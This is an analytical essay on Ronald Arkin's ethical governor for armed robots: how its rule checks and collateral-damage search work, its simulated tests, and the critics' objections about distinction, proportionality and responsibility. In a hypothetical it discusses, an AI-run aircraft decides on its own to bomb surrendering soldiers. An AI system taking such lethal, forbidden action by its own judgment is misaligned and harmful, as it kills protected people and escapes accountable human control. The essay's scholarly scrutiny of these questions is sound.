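# Critics of Ronald Arkin's ethical governor and Arkin's replies

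## How the ethical governor works and how far it was tested

The ethical governor is a software component for armed robots. It sits between the part of the robot that chooses actions and the part that fires, checks each proposed use of lethal force against coded rules of war, and blocks whatever those rules forbid. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed it in the late 2000s with Patrick Ulam, Brittany Duncan and other members of his laboratory. They meant it for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has given them a task. "Autonomous" here does not imply free will or moral agency.

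The US Army Research Office funded the work. Georgia Tech announced the award of $290,000 over three years for "an artificial conscience" for robots in *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006). In his final report to the office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin declared that the project had met all its goals. The governor was part of one half of the project. The other half was an opinion survey, in which 56 percent of respondents rejected the taking of human life by an autonomous robot.

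Some legal terms recur in the dispute. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Military necessity requires that an attack serve a real military purpose. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its forces may or must use force in a given mission.

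Arkin's central claim, and the one his critics attack, is that robots could one day obey the law of war better than human soldiers do. "That's not perfect, but better," he told the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, in an interview. He gave six reasons for expecting this in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain, even at the risk of being destroyed. It will eventually carry sensors better than human eyes, such as radar that penetrates walls. It has no fear or anger. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. It can combine data from many sources faster than a person can. A robot posted among soldiers could also record and report their violations, which might restrain them.

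Every machine lacks fear and a survival instinct, which removes some known causes of war crimes, including revenge. But better sensors and faster data processing are forecasts. The comparison with soldiers depends on those forecasts, because lacking fear does not make a robot safer if it cannot tell fighters from civilians.

Arkin's example of scenario fulfillment also supports his critics. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The computer scientist William Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons* (2013), pointed to a software fault behind the mistake. The ships' radar system had given the airliner a tracking label used within the previous hour for a fighter jet coming in to land, so the climbing airliner looked like a descending attacker. Most of the crew had correct data, but nobody challenged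 the computer. The crew did ignore contrary evidence, as Arkin says, but they accepted a machine's error instead, and a robot that took its inputs from the same system could have acted on the same error.

### The algorithm

Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, the device that keeps a steam engine within set limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the ethical governor as a "bolt-on component" and formally defines its job as preventing unethical lethal responses from reaching the weapons. The governor replaces any such response with a harmless alternative or with the null response, and the robot does not fire.

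The check runs in this order:

1. The robot's controller proposes an action, say dropping a bomb on a convoy.
2. An evidence module turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into true-or-false statements: the system has identified the target, the target is inside the designated kill zone, a hospital stands nearby. In the design, identification counts as true only when the robot's certainty passes a threshold that people set before the mission.
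3. A logic interpreter tests every active prohibition against those statements. All of them must come out false. One true prohibition is enough to stop the attack.
4. The interpreter then tests the obligations to fire, which come from the rules of engagement. At least one must be true. If no order requires the shot, there is no shot, even when the law would allow it.
5. A collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm within a permitted level.
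6. The governor passes the action to the weapon or suppresses it. After a suppression it sends the reason to the robot's planning software, so that the robot or a human commander can replan.

A separate branch handles an enemy who has surrendered or is wounded and is therefore hors de combat (out of the fight and protected from attack). The program reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

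The rules themselves are short records. Those that encode the law of war sit in a long-term store, and changing them requires two separate authorizations. Those that encode a mission's rules of engagement sit in a short-term store. The record that protects cultural property lists its type (prohibition), its origin (the laws of war), a plain-language description, a note that it is active, and this logical form:

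`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

"Discriminated" here means correctly identified. If both halves are true, the governor blocks the strike. The governor tests only the logical form, and the record includes the treaty language for human readers.

In the fifth step, the program weighs the harm an attack would do against the importance of the target. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which that weapon would succeed. It discards positions that break a prohibition, estimates casualties of every kind and damage to buildings for the rest, and keeps the least harmful one. If even that position would cause too much harm for a target of this importance, the program repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor suppresses the attack.

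Arkin and colleagues base this step on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. Walzer holds that an attacker must try to reduce harm to civilians, not merely avoid intending to kill them. The code implements this principle only partly, because it stops at the first weapon that passes and so minimizes harm for that weapon, not across all the weapons the robot carries.

How much harm is too much depends on a table. The program reduces military necessity to a number from 1 to 5, which stands for the priority of the target:

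| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's group made up these values for the demonstration. At level 5 the table sets no ceiling, so only the separate prohibitions, such as the one on hitting hospitals, restrict the weapon's use. It is harder to determine whether any table could express the legal duty of proportionality than whether the program runs.

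### Two simulated missions

In the published demonstration, a simulated drone flew over a mission area with two kill zones. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, and its orders allowed it to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside those zones. The targets had a military necessity of 2. The programmers set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

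In the first scenario, which Arkin and colleagues modeled loosely on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery lies inside a kill zone, and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence module produces statements that the target is identified, is a gathering of troops, is in the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. The cultural property rule comes out true, and the governor suppresses the strike. That rule concerns a place the simulation had classed as a landmark and does not refer to mourners.

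The second scenario is harder. An enemy convoy stands between a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out an attack on the convoy as such, and an obligation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged," is true. So everything turns on the search. The simulated weapons had these properties against a small convoy:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
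|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The search rejected release positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It found one that spared both, but none that ruled out civilian deaths. Since level 2 tolerates low collateral damage, the governor allowed the strike, even though it might kill the people in the taxi. On the invented figures, a Hellfire would probably have spared them but would have been much less likely to destroy the convoy. The search did not test the Hellfire because the bomb had already passed.

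### What the simulation tested

Both missions ran in MissionLab, a program from Arkin's own laboratory for designing and simulating robot missions. The weapon figures and the tolerances in the necessity table were hypothetical. Most important, the statement that the target was an enemy was set to true in advance. Arkin and colleagues list accurate identification as an assumption of the research and concede that it is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected better sensors and networks to change that. When they ran the demonstration, they had not yet decided how to combine the robot's own readings with outside intelligence about a target.

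The two runs show that, given true statements about the world, the program reaches the verdict its rules imply and can identify the rule that stopped an attack. They do not measure how often a robot would give the governor false statements, and they include no human soldiers for comparison. They therefore support the claim that robots would obey the law better than soldiers only by showing that one of the necessary parts can be built.

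Arkin's group did simulate a mistake, in a test of a companion program called the ethical adaptor. A robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after the governor's damage estimator has predicted no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find two dead noncombatants, and a nearby civilian building is badly damaged. The adaptor then raises a number labeled "guilt". As the number rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive, and at a preset maximum it disables all of them until people have reviewed the mission. Arkin and his colleagues say that the robot does not feel anything. In this scenario, the strike passes the governor's check because an input is wrong, and the correction comes after the deaths, partly from humans on the ground.

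The roboticist Noel Sharkey's main complaint, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), was that the governor is a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. It has no cameras or sensors of its own and no means of telling a combatant from a civilian. Sharkey was answering two legal scholars, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who had opposed a ban partly because, they said, leading roboticists were working on algorithms for distinction and proportionality. Arkin was the only roboticist they cited, and Sharkey replied that Arkin was doing research on neither.

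Sharkey's claim is right about distinction but too strong about proportionality, since the damage estimator at least attempts part of it. Sharkey also wrote that the governor has no inference engine, but the prototype contained a working logic interpreter written in the programming language Lisp. These errors do not make the demonstration convincing, because an interpreter can only reason from the statements it receives.

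Sharkey also worried that names like "ethical governor" and "guilt" encourage lawmakers to believe that a technical fix is close. He called them "wishful mnemonics", the computer scientist Drew McDermott's phrase for program labels that describe what a researcher hopes for rather than what the code does. The exchange with Anderson and Waxman suggests the worry was reasonable.

Fleischman went further and called the goal impossible, because combat changes too fast and too freely for anyone to describe it completely in a formal system. That argument concerns coding law and morals in general, but his later point is about testing. Fleischman (2015), in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, noted that Anderson and Waxman wanted each autonomous weapon tested to learn what it can and cannot do, yet never suggested where one could test such a system under conditions of war. This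 problem would apply to any successor of the governor, however good its sensors, because a firing range has no frightened civilians or enemies posing as civilians. Tests on a range may still be useful, but good results would leave much unknown about what the weapon can do in war.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the comparison with Watt's steam engine governor is misleading because it hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine benefits when the governor keeps it within limits, but the operator of a weapon wants targets destroyed and may benefit when the limits are loose. Matthias concluded that effective control is impossible in the form Arkin proposed. He stood by his rejection of autonomous war robots in an interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012).

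The design gives this objection some support. The military that uses the robot sets the certainty threshold and the priority of each target, and operators can override constraints. The two-authorization rule protects only the stored law of war. Still, "impossible" seems too strong, since armed forces already impose rules on themselves that make them give up targets. Matthias does show that a simulation in which the programmers choose every setting cannot reveal how commanders would choose them.

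Arkin in substance agrees with the charge that nobody really tested the governor. He wrote in 2013 that his group claimed no "fieldable solution" and had taken "baby-steps", among them a prototype tested in simulation, and that far better approaches might exist. He was just as cautious in the conclusions of his 2007 design report, which Schneier on Security reprinted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). There he called the first steps "very preliminary" and said it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed. He named target identification in the field and the recognition of people who are hors de combat as profound unsolved problems. He differs from his critics over what to conclude. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier, and thinks that declaring such a robot impossible does not make it so.

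That reply is fair, since a lack of testing doesn't refute a proposal. But the concession weakens Arkin's wider case. He argues for continuing because such robots might save lives, and the governor provides no estimate of how many they might save or take.

### After the demonstration

The closest thing to an official verdict on Arkin's work came in a July 2012 report on autonomy by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. As Sharkey quotes it, the task force warned that treating unmanned systems as though they could reason about morality distracts from designing proper rules of engagement. The board judged the approach without testing the software.

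In *Machine Ethics* (2019), Winfield, Michael and colleagues credited Arkin with the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor and added that it was "not tested on real robots". They knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots. One came from Arkin's laboratory, but it used a care robot. *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators* acknowledges that Arkin adapted the military architecture for this project. Parkinson's can freeze a patient's face, which leads caregivers to misread the patient, and the robot was meant to intervene when either of them behaved unacceptably.

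Shim, Arkin and Pettinati (2017), in *Intervening Ethical Governor*, put this related version of the governor on a humanoid robot, which responded to events such as a patient shouting or standing up to leave. The researchers staged the interventions, filmed them, and interviewed people aged 60 or over about whether the robot had behaved appropriately. A microphone can measure inputs such as the loudness of a voice, but determining whether a person on a battlefield is a combatant is a much harder problem.

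As of December 2026, there is no public record of the governor being tested on a physical weapon, independently evaluated, or adopted by any armed force. Classified work could exist, but nothing published points to it. Arkin, now an emeritus professor, has returned to the subject. His curriculum vitae lists conference papers from 2025 on evaluating the ethical performance of autonomous weapons, and one from April 2026, with Alan Wagner and others, that proposes a framework for benchmarking the weapons' decisions by ethical difficulty.

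## Whether the law of war can be written into a machine

In the simulated missions, programmers labeled the target an enemy. On a battlefield, the robot would have to determine whether a target was an enemy and then apply the law to what it found. Critics who doubt it could do this make three claims: that machines cannot perceive the relevant facts, that the rules require judgment no code can capture, and that a machine must meet a higher standard than human soldiers do. Better sensors would help only with perception, and engineering results could not settle which standard is right.

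Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them, accurately describes the governor as a series of yes-or-no checks followed by a proportionality calculation. The organization objects that a robot could not perform the checks reliably and that nobody can reduce proportionality judgments to a calculation.

### Telling who is a combatant

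A computer may struggle to tell whether someone is a combatant, because in many recent wars fighters have worn no uniform and soldiers have had to identify them by their conduct. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to put down their toy guns because a soldier is nearby. A human soldier could recognize her fear and see that the children were playing, but a robot might detect a person running toward it and two armed individuals, and open fire.

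Human Rights Watch concludes that no technical fix could help, because reading other people's intentions requires having emotions. Its example of children playing with toy guns near a soldier doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Nobody has to share a child's excitement to tell a toy from a rifle, or a child from an adult, and a program might learn those differences from examples. Arkin (2015) argued that robots, which don't need to preserve themselves, could take on far more risk than soldiers do while they work out whether a person is hostile. A robot could therefore wait until somebody shoots. This reply is weaker when the robot is protecting someone else, such as the soldier in the example, whose life might depend on a quick shot if the guns were real.

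In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow described the difficulty without relying on emotions. An armed drone would have to distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella while moving, from any angle and in poor light. It would also have to count unarmed people to estimate the harm to civilians. Even if it recognized every object perfectly, it would still make mistakes, because in some places men carry weapons as a matter of honor, a decommissioned tank may stand in a playground, and a foreign warship in enemy waters may only be passing through.

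His hardest example is an unconscious, gravely wounded soldier separated from his comrades. The law protects him even though he has had no chance to surrender, but to a computer he may look just like a soldier lying in ambush. A ship so badly holed that its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat may have the same radar profile as one ready to fight. Soldiers could perhaps carry electronic "surrender beacons", but an unconscious soldier can't switch one on. The governor's branch for people who are hors de combat runs only after some other component has recognized their condition, so it does not solve this problem.

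Sparrow says that people can often, though not always, recognize such situations. The question is therefore how human and machine error rates compare, and neither he nor Arkin provides those rates.

### Judgment and code

Suppose that the machine's perception were accurate. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), argued that it would still struggle, because distinction is not a sorting rule that puts every person in one of two boxes. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross has published guidelines on when they do so, with three conditions that must all hold:

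- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- **Direct causation:** the act, or a coordinated operation of which it is an integral part, can be expected to cause that harm in one causal step.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict at the expense of another. Self-defense against unlawful violence does not count, and neither does violence between civilians.

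A villager firing a rifle may be joining an ambush, defending his family against marauding soldiers, or pursuing a feud with a neighbor. A camera might record much the same thing in each case, but only joining the ambush makes him a lawful target. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to understand the tactical situation, who else is under threat, and the social setting that gives the act its purpose. The governor's design reduces all of this to one true-or-false statement, that the robot has correctly identified the target.

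Asaro shows how much that statement leaves out, but he does not show that the question has no right answer. According to the Red Cross text he quotes, the three conditions together "permit a reliable distinction". Applying them requires gathering and interpreting evidence, which soldiers under fire also do badly.

Proportionality is a better case for the critics, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether an attack is proportionate. Human Rights Watch imagines an autonomous aircraft that has located an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, and a school bus might appear. The aircraft would have to keep revising its estimate of civilian deaths and weigh them against the military advantage of killing the leader, and that advantage may also change from one moment to the next.

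The bus is mainly a problem of perception and speed, and computers are fast. Judging the leader's value is harder. Because people give the governor each target's priority, it would not detect that a leader who mattered yesterday had lost his command overnight. Sparrow also lists whether there is another way to reach the same objective, what happens if the attacker waits, whether the chance will come again, and how the enemy will respond. Whoever sets the priority must already have considered all of this, because the governor searches only over weapons and release positions.

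Courts and armed forces judge decisions about civilian harm by the standard of a "reasonable military commander". The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch infers that a robot would have to duplicate the psychological processes behind human judgment. That does not follow, because the tribunal's test concerns what an attacker could have expected, and a program might reach the same conclusions without duplicating those processes.

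It is hard to check that a machine follows the law of war. *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argued that if people cannot identify the right action, an AI cannot either. This is partly right about proportionality. Everyone agrees that an army may not destroy a full school to kill one rifleman, and engineers could test a machine on cases like that. But where reasonable commanders disagree, engineers have no agreed answers to test it against.

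Sparrow's deepest objection is that ethics is "a realm of meanings". He argues that whether a killing is murder depends on concepts such as intention, legitimacy and justice, and that why murder is a great evil depends on a network of moral and emotional responses that no set of rules contains. He thinks a program could behave ethically only by becoming a full moral agent. Arkin answers that a robot need not reproduce the full moral faculties of humans to obey the law of war better than they do.

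Arkin seems right on that narrower point. A civilian whom a robot spares is alive whether or not the robot understands why killing is wrong. Sparrow's argument counts against calling the machine ethical, but it counts against Arkin's actual proposal only to the extent that the legal categories depend on intention and legitimacy, as the example of the armed villager shows that some of them do.

A person could decide the difficult cases instead. Arkin has suggested that an operator could monitor the robot's reasoning and intervene, and others have proposed that the robot contact a human whenever its programming cannot resolve a situation. Sparrow objects that contacting a human would slow the weapon and make it depend on a radio link, when speed and the ability to work without a link are much of the reason for building it. He also argues that recognizing an ethically difficult case takes the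 same judgment as resolving it, so a machine that cannot be trusted to make the decision also cannot be relied on to ask for help.

The second objection holds only if the machine is meant to consult its operator rarely. A machine needs no moral insight to follow an order to consult an operator whenever any person is within a mile, though a weapon under that order would hardly be autonomous in a populated area. Sparrow's worry does apply to a more selective rule, because a robot that mistakes a wounded man for an ambusher may do so with high confidence, and then nothing would prompt it to consult its operator.

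### How the forecasts have aged

Many of these arguments rest on what computers could do at the time. In 2012 Human Rights Watch treated the prospect of "strong AI", a machine with general human powers of thought, as disputed and quoted a description of it as "highly desirable, but still unattainable". The same year, Asaro assumed that people would have to program autonomous systems in advance and that the systems would learn very little. The Duck of Minerva post rated the most advanced artificial agents of 2017 about as intelligent as an ant.

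All three predate today's large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can respond to situations no programmer described to them. The comparison with an ant and the argument that a machine must fail because nobody can write a rule for every scenario are now obsolete. Sparrow's version was more careful. He found it hard to imagine a computer making these judgments "short of" human-level general intelligence, which leaves open what a computer with that intelligence could do.

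This progress bears mainly on the claim about judgment. A model may apply the Red Cross's three conditions sensibly to a written case, but whoever wrote the case has already supplied the facts that a weapon would have to discover. The progress also doesn't fix Arkin's design as it stands. A learned model could produce the true-or-false statements that the governor needs, but the basis for its outputs would be much harder to inspect than a one-line rule about cultural landmarks. Human Rights Watch also feared that armies would field autonomous weapons before anyone knew whether AI could do the reasoning, and faster progress in AI does not remove that danger.

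### Narrow missions

Arkin would limit robots to specific situations. He relies on "bounded morality", a term he takes from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen for adhering to moral standards only in the situations for which a system was designed. His examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. He would use the robots alongside soldiers in intense wars between states and keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians. Even within these limits, he expects success "not soon and not easily".

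Sparrow presents the debate between Arkin and his critics as two rounds. He thinks the critics win the first, at least for crowded and complex places, but in the second he accepts much of the case for narrow missions. He notes that there are few civilian submarines, that tanks and mechanized artillery have distinctive shapes and heat signatures, and that fighting in the air or against air defenses involves relatively few objects that look military but are not. He writes that the claim that machines will never reliably tell military from civilian objects in these settings "simply looks false". If commanders also confine the weapon to a defined area where destroying any military object would be justified, they have settled most questions of necessity before the weapon starts operating.

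The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes, in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* (2012), used similar cases to argue against a ban. Even if no robot could ever handle the mother and the toy guns as well as a person, he argued, it would not follow that nations should forbid an automated weapon that hunts enemy submarines, or an unsupervised missile defense system that protects a city faster than its operators could. If robots would protect civilians better in even a few settings, a total ban would guarantee avoidable deaths. Wittes said he was agnostic about whether they ever will.

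That is a good answer to the argument that generalizes from street fighting to all fighting. But Wittes goes further than his evidence when he turns to soldiers. He points to a robot that sorts colored pills without errors and asks whether later machines might separate uniformed enemies from civilians in the same way. Pills do not try to avoid detection, but Human Rights Watch noted that insurgents could learn a robot's limitations and conceal their weapons. A man in enemy uniform may also be wounded or trying to surrender, and Sparrow thinks that restricting where the robot operates does little to make this easier to detect.

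Sparrow's concession therefore helps Arkin less than it seems to. It covers ships, aircraft and armored vehicles, while two of Arkin's three examples, room clearing and countersniper work, involve individual people in or around buildings. All three missions are narrow military tasks, but applying the law in them is not simple. A room may contain a family, a fighter who is surrendering and someone who is wounded. The perimeter in Korea is a more plausible case because few civilians enter it, but a person who crosses it could be defecting.

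Militaries might also not keep to the limits. In *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* (2022), James Dawes, a human rights scholar writing for the campaign group Article 36, predicts a "moral slide" in which states begin with restricted uses, grow accustomed to them, and then loosen the restrictions on targets and human control. Arkin himself includes "mission creep" in his list of counterarguments to answer.

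Arkin's claim that he sees no fundamental scientific barrier settles little. In 2015 he told AI researchers that if they believed robots could never outperform soldiers even in narrow battlefield situations, they must believe that AI in general is unattainable. A researcher could consistently reject this by expecting AI to succeed but doubting that anyone will be able to verify a weapon's judgment of proportionality, or by thinking that the weapons will arrive too early.

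### Better than soldiers, or good enough

Arkin also replies with his central claim that the robot need only do better than soldiers. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* supports this with a 2006 US Army survey, the first in its series to ask troops in Iraq about battlefield ethics. About 10 percent of the soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17 percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Other answers differed between the two services. The torture figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and the rest come from Arkin's list.

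| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a unit member for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

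The survey's numbers are bad, but they do not include the rate of unlawful deaths that Arkin needs for comparison with a robot. Wood (2007) explained in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that "mistreating" meant stealing from a noncombatant, needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone, not killing. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the tenth who reported mistreating people.

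The Duck of Minerva post objected that Arkin ignores the large majority who reported no mistreatment. That is fair, although the post wrongly says that 53 percent agreed that noncombatants deserve respect, when 53 percent of soldiers did not agree. A more damaging problem is that the survey took place in Iraq in 2006, during a counterinsurgency, the kind of war from which Arkin would exclude his robots. He also cites atrocities in the two world wars, but his most detailed evidence of human failure comes from a war of this kind.

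Dawes also disputes the diagnosis, arguing that atrocities come mostly from systems that teach soldiers to see others as inferior, and that most harm to civilians comes from accumulated collateral damage and mistakes. A machine without anger would prevent little of that, and it could absorb prejudice from its data. Angry troops in the survey were about twice as likely to behave unethically, which suggests that emotion does play some role. But if Dawes is right about what causes most of the harm, Arkin's case depends more on the robot's accuracy, which nobody has demonstrated, than on its lack of anger.

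Sparrow rejects the comparison between machines and how soldiers actually behave. He argues that a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by pointing out that others typically kill three. Soldiers can always refrain from such killing, so we may demand that they do, however often they fail. On this view, deploying a machine that we expect to break the rules is defensible only if the number of dead civilians is all that matters, which Sparrow calls a controversial assumption in the ethics of war. Asaro similarly argues that the allowances we make for people under extreme stress should not become the standard for designing a weapon.

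The example is powerful partly because it specifies deliberate or negligent killing. The law of war does not forbid every civilian death, and a commander who respects distinction and proportionality and takes every feasible precaution may still lawfully cause some. The dispute is therefore about whether deploying a machine with a known rate of mistakes is negligent. Armies already deploy young soldiers knowing that some will commit crimes. Sparrow can answer that each of those soldiers could have obeyed the law, but a family living nearby may reasonably care more about which force is less likely to kill them.

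Some defenders of autonomous weapons appeal to that preference, arguing that civilians would consent to robots if the alternative were more dangerous troops. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced, because the attacker has created both threats. He is right that this consent cannot justify the attack. But if the attack is lawful on other grounds, the civilians' preference is still a reason to choose the less dangerous means. An army would need trustworthy error rates for both soldiers and machines to know which is less dangerous.

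## Who is responsible when the machine kills unlawfully

A machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would still make some. A court can try a soldier who kills unlawfully, but several critics argue that if an autonomous weapon did so, there might be nobody whom a court or anyone else could fairly blame. Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines whose operators can no longer predict their behavior because the machines learn.

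### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against using such weapons at all. He wrote two years before Arkin's group reported its prototype, and his target was autonomous weapons in general. In his example, an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not misidentified anyone. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly face one here runs as follows:

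1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are the people who programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. Blaming the programmers is unfair unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns can make choices they could neither predict nor control.
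4. Blaming the officer is unfair because the officer's orders influence what the machine does without determining it.
5. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because only something that can suffer can undergo punishment.
6. So nobody can fairly answer for the death, and using the weapon is unethical.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing an enemy, he writes, we treat that enemy "like vermin", and the dead person's relatives have a right to know who did it and why. He adds that war crimes trials would be impossible without someone to try. He allows for accidents, so the premise excludes only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. On the fifth premise, he argues that if a machine's suffering moved us as a person's does, the machine would itself be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose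 of replacing soldiers with machines.

The fourth premise is the most vulnerable. Sparrow accepts that an officer is responsible for artillery shells that miss their target, and he thinks existing autonomous weapons are enough like artillery for the same rule to apply. He objects to extending the rule to machines that really choose their own targets. He compares these machines to child soldiers, who have too much will of their own for a commander to control them fully but understand too little to deserve punishment.

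That comparison may work against him. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) hold Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants responsible for killings carried out by children the group abducted and armed in Uganda and neighboring countries. Even when the task is legitimate, it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it, just as it is negligent to hand a learner the car keys and stay at home. This seems right, and it means that an officer can deserve blame without controlling the moment of the killing. But the reply depends on finding negligence, so it does not establish who is to blame if the officer had good reason to think the machine was competent.

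### The legal version

Asaro states the problem in terms of criminal law. Convicting someone of a war crime generally requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which a machine lacks. Prosecutors might instead charge the commander under the doctrine of command responsibility, which holds commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But if the robot cannot commit a crime, the commander may have had no crime to prevent or punish. Asaro fears that autonomous weapons would shield commanders in this way.

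When it published *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) added that these obstacles would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. Human Rights Watch (2015) returned to the subject in *Mind the Gap*, a report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. According to The Independent's *Killer robots*, the report concluded that a court could convict a commander who intentionally ordered a robot to commit a crime, but that prosecution was unlikely if the commander could argue that the robot had acted of its own volition. Victims could sue the manufacturer or operator, but would receive only compensation.

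The argument from deterrence is sound within limits. The threat of prison may lead an officer to check where a robot is going, though it cannot deter the robot itself. Lawmakers could restore some of that threat by making it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly. This law would punish careless officers but not careful ones. Punishing careful officers too might deter more, but it would be unfair for the reason Sparrow gives in his fourth premise.

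### Arkin's reply

Arkin titled a 2013 position paper *The Robot Didn't Do It*. He argued that year that robots have no moral agency, so the question of responsibility is the same as for other weapons, and a human must always be responsible. In his view, people who violate the law of war should answer for it "whether they are scientists, industrialists, policymakers, commanders, or soldiers".

In a debate with Sparrow at Georgia Tech in November 2013, Arkin placed responsibility on whoever gives the robot its task. *Debating Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on the event, objected that armies do not treat soldiers this way. It argued that if a commander sends a soldier on a lawful mission and the soldier kills civilians while out of contact, we blame the soldier, who made the decisions that led to the killings. The commentary is wrong to limit commanders' liability to patently illegal orders,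 because they can also be liable for failing to supervise. Its comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a soldier can take the blame in place of a commander, which Arkin thinks a robot cannot do.

Arkin is right that nobody needs to find the robot guilty. But his claim that a human must always be responsible is about what ought to happen, and he has not shown that there will always be a particular person whom it is fair to blame. The people who might be responsible range from scientists to soldiers, and each can blame the others.

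Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* argues that developers should design such systems, and assign duties around them, so that humans can be responsible. Arkin's group had already tried to do that.

### The responsibility advisor

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a "responsibility advisor", a program that an operator must work through before a mission. They partly implemented it in MissionLab, the simulator that also ran the governor's demonstration. The program has five steps:

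1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server verifies them.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. They can read its history or rehearse it in simulation.
3. The program displays the mission's obligations to fire, one at a time and in plain language. The operator must accept each one. The program also shows related cases from the news, with the laws that apply to them.
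4. The program displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too. Operators learn the other prohibitions in training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission. The program then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

In the full design, the explanations must also cover how the system establishes military necessity, determines who is a combatant, and judges what response is proportional. The operator would read expert ethicists' opinions of similar past missions. Responsibility extends to the people who write the rules of engagement and to those who translate them into code.

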